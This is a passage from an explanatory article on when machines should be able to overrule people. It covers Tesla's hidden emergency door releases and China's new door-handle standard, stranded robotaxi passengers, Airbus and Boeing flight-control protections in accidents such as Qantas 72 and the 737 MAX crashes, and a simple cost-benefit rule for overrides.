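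Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, says he had to kick his way out of a burning Model 3 in 2023. He did not know about the release lever in the front door, so he climbed into the back and broke a window with his legs (Hull, 2025, *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles*). The car had mechanical door releases only in the front.

Clouse asked NHTSA to investigate the emergency releases in the roughly 179,000 Model 3s from 2022, and the agency refused in July 2026. NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026) accepted that a concealed release could keep people from escaping a fire and lead to severe injury or death. But the agency had found only one such complaint about these cars, Clouse's own. It also rejected his argument that the design broke the federal standard for door locks. That standard is meant to keep people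 from being thrown out in a crash, and it doesn't specify where an emergency release must be or how a carmaker must label it.

Tesla's reply to Maddi is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A car can meet every federal door standard and still have a hidden release, because the standards are about keeping doors shut.

The fact that there was only one complaint is weak evidence that the releases are easy to find. Most owners never lose power, so they never need to look for the releases, and people who die in a fire cannot file a complaint. Hull and colleagues found more than 140 complaints about Tesla doors filed in the same database since 2018, although these covered all models and many kinds of malfunction.

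NHTSA preferred to address the problem with a rule, and granted a separate petition asking it to require a "robust and obvious" way out of every vehicle. A rule could cover more vehicles than a defect investigation of the 2022 Model 3, which would have affected only that car. NPR's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) lists ten other brands, including BMW, Ford and Volvo, that sell cars in the United States with some form of electronic door handle.

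But granting the petition only begins the information gathering. An agency spokesperson told Scientific American that it was not a decision to issue a standard (*Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, 2026). The petitioner wanted the rule to cover cars sold from 2030. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer at the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, thinks that date is unlikely and says some vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. In May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it when the agency made its decision. Vehicle standards also normally apply to new vehicles, so a new standard might not change anything for the owner of a 2022 Model 3.

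Tesla's chief designer said in September 2025 that the company was working on a handle that combined the electronic and manual releases, so that someone who panicked and pulled the obvious handle would also operate the manual release. Tesla told Bloomberg that it might also release the doors just before a battery died. In December it promised on its website that doors would unlock automatically after a serious collision, though it added in a footnote that some features might not be available on every car. Rescuers still could not open an unlocked door from outside if its electronic handle had no power.

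Hull also reports that people raised safety concerns about electric handles with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, while the company was developing the Model 3. According to Bloomberg, Musk insisted on the design, with manual releases for opening the doors if the car lost power.

### China's standard for door handles

In January 2026, China approved a mandatory standard, GB 48001-2026, for passenger cars and light goods vehicles. It requires every door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release on the outside and another on the inside. People must be able to open the doors without tools, even after the airbags have gone off or the battery has caught fire. Carmakers have to demonstrate this with the power off and again after a crash test.

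Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| Part of the door | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Outside handle | Withstands a force of at least 500 newtons, about the weight of 50 kg, and leaves room for a hand |
| Mechanical release inside | In plain view, on the door or within 300 mm of its edge; withstands 200 newtons |
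| Electronic button inside | Withstands 50 newtons |
| Label on the inside release | Permanent symbol at least 10 mm by 7 mm, in a contrasting colour; any text at least 6 mm high |

A 10 mm by 7 mm symbol is about the size of a small fingernail and might not help much in a cabin full of smoke. The rule about position is probably more useful, because a passenger who knows that the release is always on or beside the door can find it by touch.

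The standard takes effect in stages, according to *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles* (Monika, 2026). Models that apply for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet every requirement except the one for hand space, which applies from 1 January 2028. Models with existing approval have until 1 January 2029 to comply.

This measure mainly targets handles that need power, although news reports often call it a ban on hidden handles. In October 2026 China's market regulator published draft rules on the same subject. According to Potter's *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*, a recessed handle could stay if it worked mechanically and left a gripping space of at least 2.4 by 0.8 inches. Carmakers would have to submit extra safety documents for models already on sale by July 2027.

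Gasgoo also cites a Chinese accident database in which crashes caused by faulty door handles rose 47% in 2024, with hidden handles responsible for 82% of them. Without the number of crashes, these percentages don't show how large the problem was, and part of the rise may reflect how quickly hidden handles were spreading in those years. A single case attracted more attention, that of a Xiaomi SU7 driver who, Chinese state media reported in October 2025, had died in a fire after passers-by failed to open the doors.

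China used recalls for cars already on the road. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced that they would recall about 4.3 million vehicles, 2.98 million of them Teslas, in the largest recall in the country's history. Huang (2026) reports in *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* that the companies said in their notices that the emergency releases were too similar in colour to the surrounding trim.

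The modest remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026), is free warning labels and, for most of the cars, a software update. Tesla's update lowers the windows automatically after a collision, while the car still has power, giving occupants and rescuers a route that does not depend on the latch. It will not help if the crash cuts the power immediately or the battery dies in a car park. Leapmotor, one of the Chinese companies, said that its upgrade consisted only of a label and new window software, and that it had filed it as a recall "out of a sense of responsibility to our users".

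American owners have not received even the label. When the recall began, NHTSA said no carmaker had told it of plans for a similar recall in the United States, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026). Europe is closer to requiring that car doors open mechanically from inside and outside. Three committees of the European Parliament have voted for such a rule, according to *EU kan stoppa dolda dörrhandtag* (2026) in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, before negotiating the final text with member states.

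### Passengers in cars without drivers

A robotaxi passenger is not an operator and cannot ask a driver to pull over, but can usually press a button for help. Getting out safely depends on the door, what is outside it, and whether anyone responds.

A Waymo passenger in San Francisco reached her destination and pulled the inside handle, but the door would not open. *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, describes the incident, based on a video she posted on TikTok. She called the company through the car, and an employee asked whether she had pulled the handle twice. When she said yes, he unlocked the car remotely and she got out. She later indicated that Waymo had given her no official explanation, and her video cannot show whether the lock, the latch or the handle was at fault.

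She was in no danger, and the remote link worked. If a crash had cut the car's power, the door and the employee's command would probably both have failed. Remote unlocking is therefore a poor substitute for a mechanical release, although it can help a passenger who cannot find one.

One evening in the spring of 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. Passengers were stranded even though the doors worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that police blamed a "system malfunction", without elaborating, and that nobody was hurt. Baidu made no immediate comment.

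One passenger's car stopped just after a corner. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but no one came. The passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that help was on its way, and eventually opened the door and left. Other passengers, whose cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, stayed inside because they were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides.

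Stopping was presumably meant to be the safe response to a fault, as it is for a press. It is much less safe on a ring road, and harder to manage when many cars stop together. A company with enough staff to help one stranded passenger within five minutes can still be overwhelmed by a hundred. San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut immobilised many of Waymo's cars and people had to move more than 60 of them out of the way.

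A door is no use to a passenger while the car is moving. In June 2026, Elliot Slade was on Highway 101 in San Francisco when his Waymo drove past cones and lights into roadworks and sped up. Highway patrol officers followed, shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the roadworks and drove into a residential area. Neither Slade nor the police could steer or brake it. Estado de Minas, citing the broadcaster ABC7, says that such incidents led Waymo to recall the software in almost 4,000 cars. The company also kept its cars off motorways while it made changes.

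Emergency services in Austin, Texas, received 99 calls about sleeping Waymo passengers in the company's first nine months there. Remote staff try to wake a passenger through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital, but dispatchers have to treat some of them as possible heart attacks.

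Firefighters who answer such a call have to get into the car. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Arizona, told Bloomberg that he wants every company to use the same method for immobilising a vehicle, opening its doors and contacting remote staff (*Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, Los Angeles Times). His crews have about four minutes to respond, and he says they cannot spend that time looking up which company's car it is. A mechanical handle on the outside, like the one China will require, would let crews open the doors, but they would still need to know that the car was not about to drive away.

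## Should an aircraft's computer be able to overrule its pilot?

Firefighters can walk up to a stopped robotaxi, but an airliner can't safely stop in flight because it must keep moving fast enough for its wings to hold it up. If a computer refuses the pilot's command, it still has to fly the aircraft. Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, have disagreed for decades about whether a computer should have the authority to refuse.

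### How a wing stalls

The angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air is called the *angle of attack*. An aircraft that is sinking with its nose level still meets the air from below, so this angle can differ from the angle of the nose above the horizon. Increasing the angle of attack adds lift up to a critical angle, often around 15 degrees. Past that, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and lift drops. The wing has then *stalled*, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, even if the ground is close.

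Lift equals ½ρ*v*²*SC*, where ρ is the air's density, *v* the speed, *S* the wing's area and *C* a coefficient that depends mainly on the angle of attack. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, so an aircraft that slows to 70% of its speed needs about twice the coefficient and therefore a much larger angle of attack. Pulling up sharply also needs more lift. At 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal load, the wing's stalling speed rises by a factor of √2.5, or about 58%. A pilot who pulls too hard can therefore stall the aircraft at a speed that would be safe in level flight.

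The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely, and *flight envelope protection* is software that keeps the aircraft inside it. On an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces. The surfaces that matter most for a stall are the elevators, hinged panels on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Near the limit, pulling the stick fully back produces the largest angle of attack the software allows, a little below the angle at which the wing stalls. Another function can apply full thrust.

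This protection depends on good data. After certain failures, an Airbus changes from "normal law", the set of rules with full protection, to "alternate law", which has less. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* says that in the original design, alternate law had no envelope protection in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The pilot kept pulling the nose up until the wing stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

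Airbus has since added a pitch limit to alternate law as a software upgrade. The limit varies with altitude, and a lower one applies when the pilot lets go of the stick. A hard limit that disappears after a failure can leave pilots without help when their workload is highest, relying on manual skills they may seldom have practised.

### Why Airbus and Boeing disagree

Young and colleagues describe the Airbus system as preventing pilots from exceeding safe limits by accident. Even in an emergency, pilots cannot stall the aircraft or pull more than 2.5 g. If a collision warning sounds and a frightened pilot hauls the stick back, the computers add thrust and give the steepest climb possible without a stall. The pilot can use nearly all the aircraft's performance without having to judge where the limit is.

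Boeing gave the pilots of its 777 the final say. When they bank past 35 degrees or keep pulling back as the aircraft gets too slow, the control column takes more force to move, but a pilot who keeps applying that force can still make the manoeuvre. The stiffening accelerator pedal in some cars works on the same principle.

Boeing believes a pilot may have a good reason to exceed the limits. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 had an engine failure and lost more than 30,000 feet in an uncontrolled dive. The pilots recovered, but the forces badly damaged the airframe. Young and colleagues point out that hard protection would have blocked the control movements that saved the aircraft, but concede that it might also have prevented the dive.

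Airbus worries more about a pilot exceeding a well-placed limit, while Boeing worries more about a designer putting the limit in the wrong place, and both mistakes have happened.

### Two landings that went wrong

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. The crew had added speed because of a wind shear warning, and a tailwind further increased the aircraft's ground speed. The crew needed the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, but for about nine seconds neither worked.

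The computers allowed reverse thrust only when sensors showed weight on both main landing-gear legs. They allowed the spoilers to deploy only when they had the same signal or the wheels were spinning fast. The aircraft touched down on its right leg, and both systems were delayed because the left leg was not yet carrying enough weight and water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. Polish investigators primarily blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, but the delay used up runway the aircraft needed to stop.

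The device that failed the Warsaw crew was an interlock, like the one on a factory press, not envelope protection. It exists to prevent accidents like one listed by Young and colleagues, in which a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991 after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, killing 223 people. Letting pilots use reverse thrust whenever they liked would have helped at Warsaw but made that kind of accident easier to cause. A better test of whether the aircraft was on the ground would have helped without adding the same risk.

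The accident at Bilbao on 7 February 2001 involved envelope protection. An Iberia A320 was descending through strong gusts when its crew decided to abandon the landing, and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks. Their inputs and air rising under the wing increased the angle of attack rapidly, so the computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and kept the nose from coming up. The aircraft hit the runway so hard that its nose gear collapsed. Nobody died, but the aircraft was written off.

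Spanish investigators found that Airbus had not considered this combination of gusts and control inputs in its design. The sensors were working, so better data would not have helped. The pilots needed to slow their descent in the last few feet, but the software had no rule for weighing a brief increase in angle of attack against hitting the ground. Airbus later changed the software.

### How false data put Qantas 72 into a dive

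Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of the A330's three air data units began sending false readings. About two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down by 8.4 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs what the computers were doing in those seconds. They normally compared the angle of attack from all three units and used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it for 1.2 seconds and used a stored earlier value. This filtered out single false readings very well. But if a second false reading was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could include it in the average.

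The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the faulty unit was reporting 50.6. The average was about 26 degrees, far into a stall. The stall protection moved the elevators by four degrees to push the nose down. A second function, meant to counter a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added six more. Both stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

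The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain got it back to its original height. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive began less than three minutes after the first, and the captain's stick again had no effect for more than two seconds. By then the computers had recorded enough faults to change to alternate law, which removed the stall protection and left only the six-degree command.

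A pilot with a soft limit could have stopped the dive sooner, although perhaps not soon enough to prevent people from hitting the ceiling. The captain was using other instruments because his own display was fluctuating, and they showed that the aircraft was not stalling. He could correctly judge that the command was wrong, but he had no authority to cancel it.

Airbus had taken some precautions against this kind of error. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, long enough for the computers to reject a faulty unit. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did not respond. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse accident. The incident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. European rules allowed a failure this serious up to about once in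 10 million hours, so the design met the certification standard despite the injuries, but Airbus still rewrote the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both aircraft, which were new Boeing 737 MAXs, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading.

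The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s. This made the nose rise too easily at high angles of attack, so the aircraft did not meet the certification requirement that the control column get steadily heavier to pull. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail to which the elevators are attached. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

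On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. To bring the nose up, the captain pulled the column and pressed the electric trim switch, which moves the stabiliser. Each press interrupted MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

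MCAS was meant to change how the column felt, whereas Airbus's protection was meant to hold the aircraft within a set angle. Airbus's computers filtered the pilot's command. With MCAS, the elevators still moved when the pilot pulled, but the system worked against them by moving the stabiliser, a larger surface. After each interruption, it could move the stabiliser again from wherever it had stopped. Airbus's computers also compared three angle-of-attack readings. That safeguard failed on Qantas 72, but the A330 returned control within seconds.

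In formal terms, MCAS was easier to override than an Airbus hard limit, because two switches between the pilots could cut power to the stabiliser motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely.

But the crew of flight 610 did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing assumed that pilots would treat any unwanted movement of the stabiliser as a familiar fault and use the switches. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, which pointed the crew towards other problems. Pulling back on the column had stopped the stabiliser motor on earlier 737s, but Boeing had disabled that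 response for MCAS.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the air load on the tail made the manual trim wheel too heavy to turn. The crew then restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's handling of the aircraft.

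Pilots had also struggled against a stabiliser in an earlier accident. In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. Young and colleagues describe how the crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The A300 was an older Airbus without the A320's envelope protection, so the manufacturer's name does not reliably show whether the pilot or the computer has authority in a particular aircraft.

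Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never by more than a pilot can counter with the column. These changes restored pilots' ability to use the authority they had always formally held. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

### What the protection did over the Hudson

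On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, early in the emergency. The NTSB found that this kept the aircraft in normal law, with envelope protection working. During the last 150 feet, the aircraft was slower than he had intended, and its angle of attack was high enough to activate the protection. He could pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall while looking for somewhere to land.

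The software also kept the aircraft from pitching up as much as he commanded in the final seconds, because a function that damps pitching motion weakened the response. The aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, although the normal limit in that configuration was about 17.5. It was descending at about 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification for ditching, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage.

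Raising the nose a few more degrees might have softened the landing, but a pilot without the protection might also have stalled the aircraft just above the river. The NTSB attributed the hard impact mainly to the low airspeed, which left little energy for slowing the descent, and considered the protection helpful.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The US Air Force has clearer evidence that a machine can save pilots by taking over. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's position and path with a digital map of the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, says the system takes control only at the last instant before a collision would become unavoidable. The computer then pulls the jet up by itself.

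AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the total may now be higher. The laboratory also says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but the 98% figure describes the system's claimed capability rather than its record.

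The computer's power to overrule cannot depend on the pilot's consent, because the pilot may be unconscious. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video from a jet whose pilot had passed out, and reports that this was the fourth confirmed save. Soft limits that need the pilot to respond to a warning would not have helped him.

Auto GCAS runs in the background without any action by the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. It can therefore protect an unconscious pilot while still letting an alert one overrule it on seeing that the map is wrong. Its late timing also reduces conflict, because pilots rarely intend to fly towards a hillside until there is no time left to turn.

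This arrangement would not work unchanged in airliners. The need to avoid the ground is much easier to define than the right angle of attack in a gust at Bilbao, and an airliner with passengers cannot manoeuvre like a fighter. But Auto GCAS shows that a machine can be allowed to act first while the pilot keeps the power to override it.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the NTSB text copied by NTSB Reports (2025).

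BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigators, reports that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. Because the autopilot was flying, no pilot had given a command for a computer to refuse, so the event was a malfunction rather than a computer limiting what a pilot could do. It still matters for the argument about authority because the suspected computer can overrule the pilot.

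Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a high-energy particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Airliners mainly guard against this by running the same calculation on several channels, so that the others can outvote a corrupted one. Software can also keep spare copies of important values. Daniels, a safety engineer, suspects that new software in the A320's elevator and aileron computer included a function that the other channels did not check, though he makes clear that this is a guess.

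The suspect software, L104, was itself a safety upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) says the company developed it to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. It introduced the pitch limit in alternate law and kept envelope protection working after some failures that would previously have removed it. But it may also have introduced a new way for the computer that provides this protection to move the elevators by mistake. Regulators ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version before the next passenger flight, which presumably removed the added protections.

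Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 were still awaiting it. In the United States the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 needed work, at three hours of labour each. The agency had acted without the usual consultation because an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure.

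The cause has not been established. In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency replaced its emergency order with a permanent one, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and it lets airlines fit approved versions other than the one they went back to. The NTSB was still investigating in August.

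The BEA notice says the drop probably happened during a switchover from one elevator and aileron computer to another, and it does not mention radiation. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, cite the notice to dispute Airbus's explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two accounts may be compatible, since corrupted data could have triggered the switchover, but investigators have not established that either.

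### Why the accidents do not settle it

A list of accidents includes most of the harm done by hard limits but very little of their benefit. When a pilot pulls too hard and the computer holds the angle of attack below the stall, the flight usually continues normally and nobody writes an accident report. When the protection fails, as it did on Qantas 72, investigators may spend three years on it. The list can also miss the benefit of soft limits, because a pilot who pushes through one and avoids a collision may land without anyone investigating.

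Young and colleagues made a rough comparison of modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft. They listed accidents over about 20 years in which the aircraft were damaged beyond repair, and separated those they considered related to automation. The death totals below come from adding up the deaths in their lists, which leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents related to automation | 6 | 3 |
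| Deaths in those accidents | 191 | 478 |
| Other accidents | 6 | 10 |
| Deaths in those accidents | 143 | 424 |

They took the first row as a sign that hard automation causes more problems, but warned that they had not adjusted for the number of aircraft or for short-haul aircraft making more flights. The death counts suggest the opposite, though they depend heavily on how many people happened to be on board.

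A more serious problem is that the table does not really compare hard and soft envelope protection. All the Boeing accidents in it involved 747s, 757s and 767s, which have conventional controls, and none involved a 777, for which Boeing designed its soft protection. Of the six Airbus accidents in the first row, Bilbao is the only clear case of envelope protection blocking a command the pilots needed. Warsaw involved an interlock, and two others involved crews who had selected or misunderstood a descent mode.

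The classification is also debatable. Young and colleagues attribute the 1988 crash of an A320 at an air show in Habsheim, France, to a computer that treated a low pass as a landing and reduced thrust. The official French investigation blamed the crew for flying too low and too slowly with the engines idling, and for adding power too late. Moving that accident to the other row would change the count from six against three to five against three.

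Airbus says that envelope protection has cut loss-of-control accidents by 90% in the latest, "fourth" generation of jets, compared with the third. This is good evidence that something about the newer aircraft prevents such accidents, although they also differ in age, in other equipment and probably in how airlines train their crews. But Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 in the fourth generation, and their pilots can override the limits, so the figure supports envelope protection but doesn't show whether it should be hard or soft.

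Airlines could help answer this question by studying flights that end normally. Flight recorders store the angle of attack and the movements of the pilot's stick and the elevators, which let the ATSB reconstruct two seconds of Qantas 72. Analysts could look for every flight on which a computer restricted a pilot's command or a pilot overrode a soft limit, then simulate what would have happened under the other manufacturer's rules.

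## When should a person be able to overrule the machine?

An airline deciding whether pilots should have an override would need to know how often the computer is right to restrict a pilot's command, how pilots would use an override, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A study of every flight on which the computer restricted a command would answer only the first question.

### A simple rule

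A simple rule can illustrate how these facts fit together. Take all the commands that a limit blocks, and let *q* be the share that really were unsafe. The rest, 1 − *q*, are false blocks. If operators have an override, they will push through some share *r* of the unsafe commands, each doing harm *H* on average. They will also rescue some share *s* of the false blocks, each of which would otherwise have done harm *B*. An override is better than a hard limit when

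(1 − *q*)*sB* > *qrH*

The left side is the harm the override avoids, and the right side is the harm it lets through.

Suppose operators push through a tenth of the unsafe commands and rescue half of the false blocks, and a false block does ten times as much harm as an unsafe command. That could be true of a speed limiter if most speeding ends without a crash but false blocks tend to catch drivers in the middle of overtaking. With *H* set at 1 and *B* at 10, 1,000 blocked commands give these results:

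| Unsafe commands | False blocks | Harm the override lets through | Harm it avoids | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 95 | 250 | Override |
| 980 | 20 | 98 | 100 | Almost equal |
| 990 | 10 | 99 | 50 | Hard limit |

The turning point is an accuracy of *sB*/(*sB* + *rH*), or about 98% with these numbers. Operators should therefore be able to override even a limit that is right 95% of the time.

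Equivalently, the override is worth having when there are fewer than (*s*/*r*) × (*B*/*H*) correct blocks for every false one, which here is 5 × 10, or 50. The ratio *s*/*r* measures how well operators can tell a false block from a correct one. If they override every block, *r* and *s* are both 1, and the machine in effect has no limit. An override button for an alcohol sensor would come close to this, since a drunk driver might be as likely to press it as a sober one. A second test would distinguish the two drivers better, because it gives more information about how much the driver has drunk.

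Engineers have used this kind of reasoning before. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for choosing whether a person or an automatic system should detect a failure. It depends on how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the gains and losses from each decision, and the probability of a failure. AI researchers use a related mathematical model, the off-switch game, to study when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In practice, it is hard to get numbers such as *r* and *s*, which New York's speed-limiter trial did not report.

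### When there is no time to act

To correct a false block, an operator has to notice that the machine has intervened, realize that it is wrong, and use the override. If that takes four seconds and the danger arrives in two, *s* is zero, however skilled the operator is.

If the other numbers stay the same, reducing *s* from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the turning point from 98% to 83%. When *s* is 0.01, the turning point is 50%, so a limit that is right only slightly more often than not would do better without an override, and when *s* is zero, an override can only do harm.

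A shortage of time may also reduce *r*, because someone too slow to override a wrong block on a safe command may also be too slow to override a correct block on an unsafe one. But *r* may not fall, because a frightened driver who is already stamping on a stiff accelerator can override a correct block without deciding to.

Designers can keep *s* higher by making the override an action that the operator would take anyway. The captain of Qantas flight 72 was already pulling back on his stick, so he would have needed no extra step to override a system that gave way to a hard pull. The 737 MAX crews, however, had to diagnose the fault before they knew which switches to use.

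### Taking control without being asked

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that who should have final authority depends on the situation, although writers on automation often hold that it must be the human. The paper points out that people can be distracted, mistaken or too late, and it defends *machine-initiated trading of authority*, in which a machine temporarily takes control based on its own reading of the situation.

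Their first example is a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response. Suppose the computer recognises each correctly 95% of the time and drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking would then prevent about 90% of these crashes (0.95 × 0.95), and a warning would prevent about 63% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70).

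False alarms would be equally common with automatic braking and with warnings, but an unnecessary emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision, while an unnecessary warning mostly annoys the driver. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more evidence, but a later warning is less useful because the driver has less time to respond. The delay matters less for automatic braking because it does not have to wait for the driver.

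In their second example, a driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The car could sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore the driver's steering. Inagaki and Sheridan show that ignoring the driver prevents the most crashes, even if the computer sometimes makes mistakes. When it is wrong, though, it blocks a safe lane change. They calculate how often each outcome happens but not how much harm it does, so their equations alone cannot show when the extra protection is worth blocking safe lane changes.

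Hard protection, which a person cannot overrule, could itself be dangerous. Inagaki's Japanese essay *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?", 2018) accepts such protection if somebody can guarantee that the machine is never wrong. It then gives the example of a full petrol tanker braking so suddenly that the driver behind cannot stop in time. Swerving might be the only way to avoid a collision, but a system that considered only the traffic in the next lane could prevent it.

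Inagaki and two colleagues had already tested automatic braking and lane-change prevention in a driving simulator, with a computer that made no errors. Drivers readily accepted the braking but were less willing to be stopped from changing lanes, although this protected them better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver take back control, for example by turning the wheel harder.

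Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, start from the opposite principle, that users must always be able to override a system. They rank technology by how "assertive" it is, from displaying information to halting the user's work (a hard stop) and acting without the user (a takeover). They cite the 737 MAX as a warning of what can happen when automation does not defer to people.

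Jalaeian and colleagues based their guidelines on a review of 120 articles and on feedback from 21 practitioners who tried them on existing designs. This evidence can show whether designers find the guidelines clear and usable, but not whether a universal override would prevent accidents. Jalaeian and colleagues call for more testing and say that people need both the ability and the time to intervene, which a driver about to crash may not have.

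The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can act without permission and still let a person stop it. The US Air Force's ground-avoidance system acts without the pilot's permission, but the pilot can override it. The disagreement is about automatic limits that the operator cannot override, such as the Airbus protection that held the nose down on Qantas 72.

### Matching responsibility to ability

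Jalaeian and colleagues argue that users must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does. One could also argue that people who cannot take control of a system should not be held responsible for what it does.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that allows either solution. It states that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

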